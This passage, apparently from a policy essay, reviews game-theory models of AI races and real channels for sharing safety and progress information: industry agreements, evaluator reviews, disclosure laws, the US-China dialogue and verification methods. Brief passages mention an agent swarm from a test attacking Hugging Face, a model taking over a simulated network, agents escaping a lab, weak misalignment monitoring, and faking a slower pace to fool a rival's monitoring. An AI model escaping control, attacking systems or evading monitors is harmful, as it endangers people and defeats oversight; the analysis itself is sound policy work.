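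The missile gap doesn't fit the model very well. In the model, countries under secrecy are uncertain but not mistaken, since each knows its own capability and the true odds for its rival's. The United States was ahead but believed it was behind, which is the fifth row of the table above. It responded mainly by building missiles, and the model has no term for spending. The treaty case also fits poorly, because Argentina and Brazil stayed out of a race and the model doesn't include that option, as Emery-Xu and colleagues acknowledge.

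Whether openness would make AI safer therefore depends on how decisive the race is, which nobody can measure directly. Emery-Xu and colleagues suggest judging this by how sure people are about what more effort will achieve. In 1939 and 1940, estimates of how much uranium-235 a bomb needed ranged from one pound to 44 tons, and physicists on all sides were still publishing their results. By 1942 the Americans could forecast how long a bomb would take, and they spent far more, kept their results secret and took more risks.

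By that test, AI has become more decisive. GPT-3 and its successors showed that bigger models work better, so a lab can roughly predict how much another billion dollars will improve its models. In 2023 Emery-Xu and colleagues warned against hype about language models because experts still thought human-level AI was decades away. That reassurance is now much less convincing, and so is the case for treating the race as early and uncertain.

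Enmity (η) may matter more than decisiveness, however, and it depends on the prize. With chatbots, where second place is still valuable, η is low and knowing a rival's position does little harm. For people who think second place in a race to superintelligence is worth nothing, η is close to 1, and learning that the rivals are level is about as harmful as information can be in the model.

### A close race or a clear leader

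*Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022), a preliminary draft, finds that a visible gap between rivals is not always safer than a level race. In its model, two countries' knowledge grows by chance over time. In every period, each country can deploy its most powerful version of a technology or a weaker but safer one, or wait until it knows more. Each can see how much the other knows, and each would rather lose than suffer a disaster.

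When enmity is moderate, or the laggard is too far behind to win even by cutting corners, the laggard waits. The race is then safer with a clear leader than if the laggard caught up, as in the example of Alder and Birch. When enmity is high and the laggard's inferior technology still has a fair chance of winning, the laggard gambles, which can push the leader to take more risk. The race then becomes safer if the laggard catches up. Stafford and colleagues compare this to runners near the end of a race, where those far behind give up and those neck and neck run honestly, but someone a little way back may take a short cut.

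The result differs from the previous model's partly because countries in Stafford's model can wait, whereas Alder and Birch had to choose their safety levels once and for all. A country that has just drawn level can hold off because it has as good a chance as its rival of learning to use the technology safely. Real labs can also wait, though waiting has disadvantages, so learning that a rival is slightly ahead may be more dangerous than learning that it is level. If so, the common estimate that Chinese models are a few months behind American ones is worrying, at least for anyone who believes that enmity is high.

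### Learning that a rival has stopped

In *Racing to Ruin*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) model firms that know each other's positions well enough but are uncertain whether a rival has stopped. They introduce the model with an exchange from January 2026, when an interviewer asked Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind whether he would support a pause if he knew that every competitor would pause too. "I think so," he said. Dario Amodei agreed, but added that it was very hard to have an enforceable agreement.

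In the model, two firms advance at the same speed until they stop, and stopping is permanent. A firm's profits rise with its own progress and fall with its rival's. The further the leading firm goes, the higher the risk of a disaster that ends both firms' profits, but the risk disappears once both have stopped. Early on, each firm prefers to continue regardless of what its rival does. Later the risk grows so large that each would prefer to stop if the other did.

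If each firm can see immediately when the other stops, neither races past the point where the profits from racing alone no longer justify the risk. A firm that stops there knows that its rival will notice and stop too, so going first is safe. But if news of a stop arrives late, the firm that stopped loses ground while the danger continues. If the lag is long enough, racing until disaster becomes an equilibrium, meaning that neither firm can do better by changing course alone. If the lag is short, both firms always stop eventually, but each would like the other to go first. The delay this causes shrinks roughly in line with the lag.

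Fudenberg and Koh then add distrust, with each firm thinking its rival may be a "crazy" type that never stops. Better detection can then make matters worse before it helps. Their numerical example shows why, if we take its unit of time to be a year. Racing brings disaster at an average rate of once a year, and firms discount future profits by 10% a year. Racing until disaster is worth 1.18 years of current profits, stopping alone while the rival races on is worth 0.74, and stopping together is worth 10.

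Suppose Alder and Birch have agreed to stop today, and Alder thinks there is only an 8.3% chance that Birch is rational. Alder could keep racing until it sees proof that Birch has stopped. If Birch is crazy, this saves Alder 0.44 years of profits. If Birch is rational, waiting for proof leaves Alder worse off, because a disaster may strike before the proof arrives.

- If proof takes four years on average, waiting costs 5.9 years of profits when Birch is rational. Weighted by the 8.3% chance, the expected cost is 0.49 and the expected saving is 0.40, so Alder stops.
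- If proof takes one year on average, waiting costs only 3.1 years of profits. The expected cost falls to 0.26 against the same saving of 0.40, so Alder waits.

Birch reasons the same way, so neither stops. At this level of trust, if detection takes more than about 28 months, the firms could either stop together or race until disaster. If it takes between 7 and 28 months, they always race until disaster. If it takes less than 7 months, stopping first becomes worthwhile because a rational rival will soon follow.

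This trap arises only in a fairly narrow range of beliefs. With these numbers, faster detection leads firms into it only if they put the chance of a rational rival between about 7% and 12%, and few executives can be that suspicious of their competitors. If disaster came at a rate of 0.6 a year instead of 1, the range would be about 34% to 42%, a level of suspicion that is easier to imagine between Washington and Beijing. Outside the range, faster detection either helps or doesn't change whether the firms race until disaster.

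The trap also depends on the assumption that stopping is permanent. Real pauses are temporary, and OpenAI's in September 2026 lasted less than two weeks. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, published two months after *Racing to Ruin*, Fudenberg and Koh let firms slow down and speed up as they like. In their model, safety research advances at a fixed rate, more slowly than a racing firm. A disaster can happen only while the more advanced firm is ahead of safety research, so two firms that keep pace with it run no risk. Each firm can keep the other to that pace by threatening to race if the other exceeds it.

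Whether the threat works depends on the level of risk. If the risk is low, firms do better by racing than by pacing, and no threat can restrain them. If the risk is intermediate, both are stable, and firms could get stuck in either. If the risk is high enough, a firm would rather slow down than race, even against a rival that never slows.

In a later version of the model, a firm's progress stays hidden until it deploys its AI models, so it can build a lead before its rival notices that it is racing. If safety advances at half a racing firm's speed, a year of secret racing against a rival that keeps pace with safety gives the firm a half-year lead, which it keeps even if the rival then starts racing. At intermediate levels of risk, firms continue to keep pace with safety only if the delay before progress becomes visible is short enough.

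The next table uses their equations to give the longest lag at which pacing still holds in one invented case. In this case, racing raises a firm's profits by 50% a year, its rival's racing lowers them by 45%, safety advances at half speed, and firms discount the future by 10% a year.

| Annual rate of disaster while ahead of safety | Longest hidden lag that pacing survives |
|---|---|
| Below 2.5% | None |
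| 3% | About 3 months |
| 5% | About 16 months |
| 10% | Almost 4 years |
| 25% or more | Any |

Firms that think the danger is modest therefore need to see inside each other's laboratories, while firms that think it is severe can rely on the public record. This may be why the pacing campaign of 2026 emphasized outside evaluators so strongly. Fudenberg and Koh also suggest using them, and name METR, a group that tests AI models, as an evaluator that could work inside a company and report on its unreleased models. Seeing inside makes pacing possible but doesn't guarantee it, because two firms that each expect the other to race may both race even if they can see each other's progress without delay.

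### Safety: conduct, methods and warnings

Information about how careful a rival is has a simpler effect. In Emery-Xu's model, a lab that learns that a level rival has become a little more careful becomes more careful itself, matching about half of the change if η is 1 and three quarters if η is 0.5, whatever the decisiveness. It responds to a small cut in a rival's care in the same way, which fits Fernández Domingos and Han's finding that players copied a rival's unsafe moves. A lab that can prove it is careful therefore makes its rival somewhat safer, and a rival that wrongly suspects a lab of cutting corners becomes less careful.

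Sharing safety methods can backfire. In Stafford's model, with enmity at 0.3, both countries always deploy their most powerful version of the technology if each deployment has less than about a 17% chance of causing a disaster. Between 17% and 20%, there is an equilibrium in which the laggard holds back, and above 20% there is one in which the leader does too. A safety advance that cuts the risk from 21% to 16% could therefore raise the overall chance of a disaster, because two countries that had been holding back would start deploying. Further improvements lower the overall chance, and they start to do so sooner when enmity is higher, because the countries would have deployed the technology anyway. This is a reason for caution about small improvements, but not for keeping large ones secret.

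A lab that warns about a danger also reveals something about its position, and Ding models how much a rational rival should infer from the warning. Labs with valuable leads tend to keep quiet, so a warning is weaker evidence of a lead than the same finding from a compulsory test. When the evidence is still strong enough to tempt the rival to speed up, the rival does so after some warnings but not all. If it always did, the advanced labs would stop issuing warnings, and the remaining warnings would come from labs not worth chasing.

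Ding finds that if a government pays labs to report dangers, it gets more warnings, but each one is more likely to make a rival hurry. The average progress of the labs that report doesn't change, so an official who studied only the reports wouldn't notice the problem. Adding a confidential channel, through which a lab warns defenders but not the public, sharply reduces how often a public warning makes a rival hurry. If a lab's only benefit from warning people is a lower risk of an accident that would hurt it too, voluntary warnings make everyone safer on balance, because a lab that expected otherwise would keep quiet.

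In *The IAEA Solution*, another preliminary draft, Stafford and Trager (2022) ask whether a leader could persuade a laggard to give up the most dangerous line of research in exchange for other discoveries. They take the idea from the Non-Proliferation Treaty, under which nuclear powers help other countries with civilian nuclear energy in return for a promise not to build bombs. About 40 countries could build nuclear weapons, but only nine have.

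Paying the laggard not to race would not work as well as sharing knowledge with it. If the leader paid in instalments, it would eventually get so far ahead that the laggard could no longer threaten to race, and then the leader would stop paying. The laggard can foresee this, so it would refuse the deal. If the leader paid all at once, the laggard could take the money and race anyway. Shared knowledge keeps the laggard close enough to start racing again if the leader cheats, which gives both sides a reason to keep their word. The bargain can hold even when neither side can monitor the other perfectly.

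Stafford and Trager find that when the prize for being first is high, rivals can avoid a race only if the gap between them is neither too small nor too large. A leader has little reason to offer a deal to a laggard too far behind to threaten it. This result complicates the case for American export controls, which aim to widen the gap with China, because a wide enough gap would remove any reason to make such a deal.

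But the nuclear comparison makes sharing AI technology look safer than it is. Reactors and bombs need different equipment, and inspectors can tell them apart, but critics still say that help with civilian nuclear programs has spread weapons technology. The methods that make an AI model better at chemistry may also make it better at AI research. Stafford and Trager set aside the question of how to measure research gains, which would be the hardest part of a real agreement.

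### Two players and one disaster

Most of these models have two players, but at least three American companies are at the frontier, and several Chinese ones are close behind. Armstrong's model allows for more. With an enmity of 1 and a μ of 2, going from two teams to five raises the risk from 0% to 60% if teams know nothing, from 33% to 67% if they know their own capability, and from 42% to 67% if they know everyone's. With five teams, it makes almost no difference how much each knows about the others. It matters much more how many there are. (Extra teams can reduce the risk if capability matters a great deal and teams know only their own, since a weak team then rarely wins.)

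The models also usually assume that only the winner can cause a disaster. But AI labs run risky experiments before anyone wins, and the swarm that attacked Hugging Face in 2026 came from a test, not a finished superintelligence. Emery-Xu and colleagues try a version in which the loser's precautions also count. Each country then takes less care, because it bears the full burden of its own caution but gets only part of the benefit. If both labs' precautions counted equally in the level example above, each would choose a safety level of 0.25 instead of 0.5, and the risk would rise from 50% to 75%.

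The effect of danger on the race also depends on whether the danger persists after a pause. In *Racing to Ruin*, it ends when both firms stop. Fudenberg and Koh sketch an alternative in which existing systems stay dangerous, and the effect reverses. Firms that expect a disaster sooner or later have less future profit to protect, so a higher background risk makes them race for longer. A leader who says the technology is already out of control may be giving rivals a reason to keep racing.

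Rivals also disagree about the payoffs. In *Racing to Ruin*, the danger is the same whichever firm is in front. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) considers players who differ in how safely they would build AI, and describes a "Saviour's Trap", in which a player that expects to be the safer developer has an additional reason to go first. That is close to Anthropic's argument for staying at the frontier. Two labs could each believe they are the safer developer, and seeing each other's benchmark scores would not show which is right. Payoffs also depend on the choices a model allows. In *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, which uses the same formula for winning as Emery-Xu's model, a country either observes a moratorium or races with a fixed 85% chance of avoiding disaster. It cannot cut safety further when a rival gets close, so this model leaves out the race to the bottom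 that makes openness dangerous in the others.

Finally, the information that developers receive in these models is nearly always true. Ding's warnings come with proof, and Fudenberg and Koh's firms never receive a false report that a rival has stopped. Khrushchev's claims about his missiles and Altman's claim about a Chinese "Manhattan Project" were not reliable in this way. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, a developer that could fake a slow pace would in effect lengthen the time before its rival discovered its real pace. In the invented case with a 5% annual risk, it would gain if it could keep this up for much longer than 16 months.

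## Attempts to share information between companies and between governments

In formal models of races, learning how far a rival has progressed can make the race more dangerous, while learning that the rival is careful or has stopped usually makes it safer. Since 2023, companies and governments have opened several channels for sharing such information, most of them about safety. Channels that reveal a company's progress mostly reveal it to officials, and only the newest could show that a company had stopped.

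| Arrangement | What it reveals | Who sees it |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier Model Forum agreement, 2025 | Threats, security flaws, dangerous abilities | Member companies |
| OpenAI's and Anthropic's tests of each other's models, 2025 | Safety of released models | Everyone |
| METR's review of Anthropic, 2026 | Safety practices | METR, and the public in part |
| Speed figures from OpenAI and Anthropic, 2026 | Position | Everyone |
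| American vetting of models before release | Position | US government |
| Disclosure laws in California and the EU | Safety practices, and a little about position | Regulators, and the public in part |
| US–China AI dialogue | Testing methods and incidents | The two governments |
| Manchester Compact (proposed) | Risks and incidents | Undecided |
| Evaluators working inside Anthropic | Safety practices, and whether work has stopped | The evaluators |

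### Comparing safety work

OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft founded the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for safety research, in July 2023. Amazon and Meta joined the following year. In March 2025 the forum announced that its members had agreed to tell one another about flaws in their models' defences, attempts to attack or misuse the models, and abilities that could cause large-scale harm. A lab that reports a dangerous ability shows the others some of its internal capability, but the agreement doesn't cover release dates or training plans, which would reveal much more. Members share the information in confidence, so outsiders can't check what they share or whether it has slowed anyone down. Neither xAI nor any Chinese developer was a member when the forum announced the agreement.

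In the summer of 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic each ran safety tests on the other's models with some of the usual safeguards switched off, and published the results that August. OpenAI found that Claude models declined to answer up to 70% of the questions in a test for made-up facts, while its own o3 and o4-mini answered more questions and got more of them wrong. Anthropic judged o3 about as well behaved as its own models, but thought GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 were too willing to help with dangerous requests.

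The models tested were already on sale, so outsiders could repeat much of this work, and neither company learned much about the other's position. OpenAI had released GPT-5 three weeks before the results came out, and Anthropic had not tested it. That month Anthropic also cut off OpenAI's general access to Claude, saying OpenAI's staff had broken its rule against using Claude to build competing products. Anthropic said it would still allow access for safety tests.

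METR saw more of Anthropic's work than OpenAI had seen. On 20 October 2026 it published a *Review of the 'Misalignment in high-stakes settings' section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, which examined Anthropic's claim that the risk of catastrophic harm from its models' misalignment had been low in July. METR's best guess was that the claim was right, mainly because the models weren't yet capable of such harm. It was less confident in the safeguards, and called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment".

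Anthropic left some examples out of the public version of its report. METR, which saw them, thought the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. A rival that read only the public version would therefore think Anthropic was more careful than it was. In Emery-Xu and colleagues' model, that mistake makes the rival slightly more careful too, so publishing the examples might do some harm as well as good.

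Six weeks later, Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed its next training run. METR's criticism may have contributed, but *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Amodei as writing that the company acted on its own initiative, "to hold ourselves to a higher standard of safety".

### Two scales for speed

OpenAI and Anthropic both publish figures on how much AI contributes to their own research, though they count different things. These figures are the closest thing to a public measure of each company's position relative to its competitors, since a lab's speed now depends partly on how much of its research AI can do.

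| Company | What it counts | Figure |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Days of agent work for each day of human work, mid-August 2026 | 3.1 |
| OpenAI | Median researcher's daily use of agents, at list prices | over $600 |
| Anthropic | Share of AI research and development led by Claude, August 2026 | 26% |
| Anthropic | Share of code contributions written by Claude, September 2026 | over 90% |
| Anthropic | How often Claude's choice of the next research step held up against a researcher's, April 2026 | 64% |
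| Anthropic | Speed of research compared with working without AI, August 2026 | under 2 times |

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) explains that the 3.1 is the ratio of its agents' total running time to its researchers' eight-hour days. The ratio was below 1 until June. An agent that spends all night on a bad idea raises the ratio as much as one that makes a discovery, and OpenAI warns that progress probably won't keep pace with such numbers. OpenAI also found that people had to step in at least once in more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours.

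Anthropic's last figure, on how much AI speeds up its research, is the one a rival would most want. Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026) reports that, in its August risk report, the company said AI had made its research significantly faster but that it did not yet believe the speed had doubled. Anthropic can only estimate how fast the work would have gone without AI. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* describes the source of the 64% figure, an experiment on difficult moments in real research sessions. The same test gave 51% in November 2025, so it is more useful for tracking Anthropic over time than for comparing it with other companies.

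The figure for code is probably the most reliable of the set, because Anthropic gave it in an October securities filing, as Infobae reported, and investors can sue a company over false statements in such filings. It is also one of the least informative, since a lab that writes 90% of its code with AI may still move more slowly than one that writes 60% that way.

Suppose Birch's managers read that Alder's agents do three days of work for each human day, and know that AI leads a quarter of their own projects. They can't tell from these figures which company is faster, but they may still be alarmed because both numbers are rising. AFP's *OpenAI and Anthropic unveil AI speedometers but no brakes* (2026) reported on 8 December that OpenAI and Anthropic disagree about the unit of measurement and about the speed at which they should slow down.

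Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, proposed *perplexity* as a common unit on 22 November, according to the technology outlet InfoQ. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts text, so lower is better. A model with a perplexity of 8 is, on average, as unsure of the next token as if it were picking among eight equally likely ones. If a neutral body kept a secret collection of texts, every lab could run its unreleased models on it and report one number on the same scale.

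Perplexity mostly reflects pretraining, however. Much of the progress since o1 has come from reinforcement learning, which can make a model far better at mathematics without making it better at predicting ordinary text. A lab could therefore have a large lead even if its model's perplexity is unremarkable.

Nobody has shown that either company sped up because of the other's figures. Both were already automating their research as fast as they could, so any effect would be hard to see. OpenAI wants the law to require companies to publicly track their progress toward self-improving AI. In a separate policy statement, it asks governments to develop common measures and set shared thresholds at which development should slow or stop.

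### What officials learn

The US government is beginning to get information about several companies at once. Its May 2026 testing agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI grew out of Biden-era deals that officials had renegotiated, according to The Star's *US to assess new AI models before their release* (2026). On 2 June President Trump signed an executive order under which developers can voluntarily give the government access to their most advanced models 30 days before release, JURIST reported in *Trump signs executive order calling for government access to frontier AI models*.

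The rules for that testing are secret. The White House said on 3 August that it had finished them on time, but did not say what they contained, who had seen them or when companies would start using them (Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026)). The next day it went through the rules with the largest companies and said it had no plans to publish them (Forlini's *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (2026)). Nolan (2026) reported in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* that smaller labs complained.

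If the scheme works as planned, officials will know a month early how the next models compare, and rival companies won't. That might be good, because in Armstrong and colleagues' model, rivals take the greatest risks when they can see they are level. A government can check for dangers without telling companies how they compare. It could also reassure a company that a rival isn't as far ahead as it fears. But that would mean passing one company's secrets to another, and companies that expected this would stop volunteering.

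After Anthropic and OpenAI told the government about weaknesses they had found in cryptography, the National Security Agency asked both companies to pause the work and to limit any later work to a small team coordinating with the agency, according to a New York Times report that Digg summarised in December. In their joint statement of 5 December, the companies announced new safeguards but no pause.

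California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53), which took effect in January 2026, requires the largest developers to publish their safety frameworks, and to publish a report when they release a new model. They must tell the state's Office of Emergency Services about a critical safety incident within 15 days, or within 24 hours if it threatens lives. They must also send the office regular summaries of the risks from models they use only internally. Few other disclosure rules cover internal capability. The public doesn't see those summaries, and companies may redact trade secrets from what they publish.

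The EU's AI Act requires developers to disclose something closer to a lead signal. Since August 2025, a developer has had to notify the European Commission within two weeks of learning that a model has used, or will use, more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations in training. The Commission can therefore learn of a large model before its training ends. It must publish a list of such models, subject to trade secrets. Developers must also assess the models' risks and report serious incidents.

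Thresholds like this would have missed DeepSeek's V3, the model behind the alarm of January 2025. By a standard rule of thumb, training takes six operations per token for each parameter used. V3 used 37 billion parameters at a time and trained on 14.8 trillion tokens, which comes to about 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations, a third of the European threshold and a thirtieth of California's.

On 30 November 2026 the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, said that Britain would use its 2027 presidency of the G20 group of large economies to seek a "Manchester Compact" covering human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks, and beneficial use, according to the Prime Minister's Office. The plan's main advantage is that both the United States and China belong to the G20. Burnham has also indicated that international principles should come before a British AI law, so Britain may ask other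 countries for disclosures that its own law doesn't yet require.

Its AI Security Institute has been more forthcoming. On 1 December it published results showing that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra had taken over the institute's hardest simulated company network in every completed run. Rivals can rely on these results more than on a company's own claims, but it is unclear whether the results made them more careful or more anxious.

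None of these laws and schemes has demonstrably slowed a developer. A 30-day wait before release could, though a company can hand over its model and finish other preparations during the wait.

### Why companies don't tell rivals more

In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei calls some kinds of coordination between companies "legally challenging" and says they will need the government's support. American and European competition law forbids agreements between rivals that restrain trade. Anthropic could lawfully delay a training run on its own, but if it agreed with OpenAI and Google that all three would put off their next runs by six weeks, they would be agreeing to limit what they produce, which is close to what a cartel does.

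Good intentions are a poor defence under competition law. An American engineers' society forbade its members to bid against one another on price, arguing that price competition would lead to unsafe buildings. In 1978 the US Supreme Court refused to consider that as a justification. In 2021 the European Commission fined Volkswagen and BMW €875 million because they and Daimler had agreed not to compete on cleaning diesel exhaust beyond the legal minimum. The carmakers had not fixed prices, but they had restricted technical development, as an agreement to limit the pace of AI would.

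Even a public appeal to competitors can carry antitrust risk. In 2006 the Federal Trade Commission treated remarks that an American publisher of newspaper coupons had made on a call with investors as an invitation to its rival to collude. Essays urging competitors to slow down are very different because they argue for public rules, but a cautious lawyer would still see a similarity. Joint safety standards generally carry much less legal risk than joint limits on the speed of development, which is probably one reason the Frontier Model Forum focuses on threats and test methods.

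Congress could pass an exemption from competition law. During the COVID-19 pandemic, the government used the Defense Production Act to give antitrust protection to companies that coordinated supplies of medical equipment. Companies can also ask the Justice Department for a letter stating whether it would challenge a planned agreement. Competition law is a real obstacle, but a company that doesn't want to slow down can also use it as a respectable excuse.

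Trade secrets limit disclosure even where the law encourages it. OpenAI says it will balance openness about its research against "the need to protect security and proprietary information". That is reasonable, because Microsoft's six months with BERT showed that a published method can greatly help a rich competitor. But a company can give the same reason for withholding whatever embarrasses it, and readers of the public version can't tell the difference, though METR could, at least in part, because it saw what Anthropic had removed.

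Security is a better reason for secrecy when the information concerns an attack. Anthropic and OpenAI can hardly publish the cryptographic weaknesses they found just to show how far each has got. Their joint statement at least shows rivals and the public that both companies have such findings, without revealing which is ahead.

Companies also risk spurring a rival when they publish a lead. Haotian Ding's model shows why a lab with a valuable lead has the most to lose from a warning. Such a lab should also have the most to lose from publishing figures on its speed, but companies publish them anyway, presumably because investors and recruits like to see them. A slow lab has no such reason, so if publication stays voluntary, the figures will make the field look faster than it is.

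### Washington and Beijing

American and Chinese officials held their first formal talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024. Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* describes the meeting as a mismatch, because the Americans sent technical experts while the Chinese delegation included political and foreign-policy officials. That November, Presidents Biden and Xi agreed that humans should control any decision to use nuclear weapons. The Trump administration did not resume the talks until 2026.

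In July 2026 Reuters reported that the US and China planned to hold talks on AI in September, with Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent leading the American side. Paul Triolo expected the two sides to look for agreement on basic terms, "like what defines a frontier AI model", according to the Washington Examiner's *US and China reportedly set to have artificial intelligence talks in September*. Asia Times (2026) reported that Chinese state media and commentators treated the plan as a lead signal. They said Washington wanted talks because it feared Beijing was gaining the upper hand, particularly after China had formed AI partnerships with 28 countries that month.

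The first session of a US-China dialogue on AI took place in September as part of a round of trade talks, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). During Xi's state visit to Washington that month, the two governments agreed to hold a regular AI dialogue and to set up a channel for reporting AI incidents. Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026) lists both agreements.

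The White House called the same agreement a "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue". According to *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), "super intelligence" is Trump's preferred name for AI in general, so the name doesn't imply a more ambitious agreement. Because the two governments use different words for the subject of their talks, they need to settle some basic terms.

Before the presidents met again in Shenzhen in November, Bessent said that the dialogue would let the two sides share testing methods and alert each other directly to serious incidents (The Straits Times, *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition*, 2026). Afterwards he said that Trump and Xi had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). If his account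 is accurate, this agreement goes well beyond the nuclear promise of 2024. BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI* (2026) reports that the presidents also discussed superintelligence without defining it.

The incident channel resembles the hotline that the United States and the Soviet Union set up in 1963, after the Cuban missile crisis. The hotline gave leaders a way to explain an alarming event before the other side reacted, and an AI channel could do the same if a swarm of agents escaped from an American lab and attacked Chinese computers. Each government would largely have to trust the other's account. The hotline did not limit either side's weapons, and the Soviet stockpile of warheads kept growing for more than twenty years afterward.

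The US and Chinese governments have announced nothing that would show either one how advanced the other's AI is, or commit either to slowing down. The United States tightened its restrictions on AI chips shortly before Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen. Ng (2026), in *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*, describes the presidents holding hands and briefly hugging while the chip dispute remained unresolved. CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* (2026) reports that analysts thought the new curbs would test the improved relations.

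Amodei wants both talks with China and firm export controls. These are consistent if the controls keep China too far behind to race. But they fit badly with the bargain Stafford and Trager describe, in which the leader shares discoveries with the laggard in return for restraint, because testing methods are a small thing to offer a country that wants chips.

### Checking that a rival has slowed down

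If companies or governments agreed to slow down, each would need evidence that the others had kept their word. Verification is the least developed part of the subject. *Verification Methods for International AI Agreements* (Wasil et al., 2024) lists ten methods. Some work from a distance, such as satellite images and records of energy use. Others need access to data centres, chip factories or developers' offices, or depend on features of the chips.

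Electricity use is the easiest thing to observe. An advanced training chip draws about 1.4 kilowatts, including its server and cooling. A site with 100,000 of them needs about 140 megawatts, enough for more than 100,000 American homes, and its substations and cooling equipment show up in satellite photographs. Epoch AI already uses such photographs and building permits to track the construction of large data centres. But DeepSeek trained V3 on 2,048 chips, which would draw about 3 megawatts, no more than a large hospital might use.

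Finding a data centre also doesn't show what its owner is doing there, and OpenAI has published an example. On 7 August 2026 it restricted work on its Astra model after finding early signs that the model might have critical hacking abilities. Over the next week, the computing that researchers used for reinforcement learning on models like Astra fell by 59.2%. But researchers moved to other models, and the increase there made up about 85% of the fall. Those figures imply that the total dropped by only about 2%, so a foreign inspector reading the electricity meter would not have noticed the restriction.

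OpenAI itself concludes that discussions about pace need to cover how labs use the computing power that a restriction frees up. A lab that postpones one large training run can use the chips for smaller experiments or a different model, and might end a six-week delay with better methods than it would otherwise have had.

Chips could keep a record of their own use. Shavit (2023), in *What Does It Take to Catch a Chinchilla?*, proposed a system with three parts:

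- Software built into each chip occasionally saves a copy of the model weights in its memory, in a form that an inspector can retrieve later.
- The developer keeps enough records of each training run to prove how it arrived at those weights.
- Inspectors track sales of chips so that nobody can build up a large undeclared stock.

Inspectors could check a random sample of chips instead of all of them. If a company used 1% of its chips for forbidden training, a sample of 300 would include at least one of those chips about 95% of the time (1 − 0.99³⁰⁰). This assumes that the company declares all its chips, that it cannot tamper with the saved copies, and that the forbidden training left a copy on each chip it used.

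Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud tested part of the idea in *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data* (2023). They showed that a verifier could catch many kinds of false training records for language models, but they used models far smaller than those at the frontier. Nvidia said in December 2025 that it had built optional software that could help locate its chips. Amodei supports a chip-security bill in Congress, according to Mowshowitz. Tracking where chips are would help enforce export controls, but wouldn't reveal what anyone is training.

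Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) reviewed the field in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*. They think states could eventually check one another through six largely independent layers, including security features in chips, separate monitoring devices attached to chips, and people such as protected whistleblowers. If one layer failed, the others might still detect cheating. But the researchers also say that engineers have yet to build or properly test many of these tools, so states are unlikely to be able to verify a treaty with them next year.

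Inspection by people doesn't need new hardware. Under Amodei's plan, outside evaluators would check whether a company keeps its commitments and examine both how it trains models and the finished product. He compares them to the supervisors that regulators sometimes place inside banks. In the second essay, he says that evaluators have begun working with Anthropic and that a White House accord encourages similar steps across the industry.

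Such people could see whether Anthropic has really postponed its large training run, which the electricity meter can't show and outsiders now have to take on Amodei's word. They could also check whether the company keeps to its 14-day wait, since internal records of who used the new model and for what would reveal any breach.

Access alone does not ensure that problems get fixed. Federal Reserve supervisors found weaknesses at Silicon Valley Bank before it collapsed in 2023, but the Fed's own review concluded that they had not done enough to make the bank fix them. Evaluators at Anthropic have less power than bank supervisors because they are there at the company's invitation. Pachocki wants auditors, government agencies or international bodies to enforce mandatory standards, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI’s chief scientist says no lab should keep scaling at maximum speed*. The Rundown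 AI (2026) noted that his appeal did not specify which labs would take part, what would force them to slow down or who would verify it.

Inspections are much harder to agree on between governments. Russians and Americans eventually counted each other's missiles on site, but they could do so without seeing the secrets inside. An inspector who can read a lab's training records could take home the methods that make its models good. Washington and Beijing have announced no inspections of any kind.

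### Does knowing help?

Even if all these tools worked, they might not calm anyone. Several of the best-documented escalations since 1957 came from people who knew fairly accurately where their rival stood.

Accurate information about a rival has not always led governments or companies to hold back. McNamara planned a fifteenfold increase in missiles in the same month that satellite photographs reduced the estimate of the Soviet force to a handful. American officials knew in 2022 that China was behind, and restricted its access to chips for that reason. Google's executives understood OpenAI's technology well when they declared an emergency over ChatGPT. Anybody could download DeepSeek's R1 and test it, and no large American company is known to have cut its spending as a result. DARPA's leaders had visited Japan and seen that it was behind, but still asked Congress for funding.

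These people were worried about other things, or wanted the money for other reasons. Google feared for its customers, and the US government feared what China might do later. Even a perfect measure of each rival's current models would not have eased either fear.

Publishing more information may not help if nobody reads it carefully. China's published plans barely mention AGI, but Americans talked more and more about China racing to build it. In Transformer, Matt Sheehan worries that American policymakers will rely on an increasingly unrealistic picture as that story becomes more widely accepted. When Washington proposed talks in 2026, Chinese commentators took the proposal as evidence that America was losing.

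This is a strong argument against expecting much from sharing benchmarks, speed figures or early notice of training runs. But it is weaker than it looks, since it relies on cases that became famous because they escalated and leaves out any alarms that good information prevented. Accurate information also seems to have made some escalations smaller, including McNamara's.

More importantly, nearly all these cases concern a rival's position. The 2026 proposals concern whether a rival has slowed down as it promised, and nuclear history is more encouraging on that question. American satellites photographed Soviet launch sites for more than a decade before the United States and the Soviet Union agreed in 1972 to freeze their numbers of long-range launchers. The photographs hadn't stopped the arms race, but they made it possible to check the freeze. In 1987 the two governments agreed to destroy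 a whole class of missiles, with inspectors on site, and by 1991 they had eliminated 2,692 of them.

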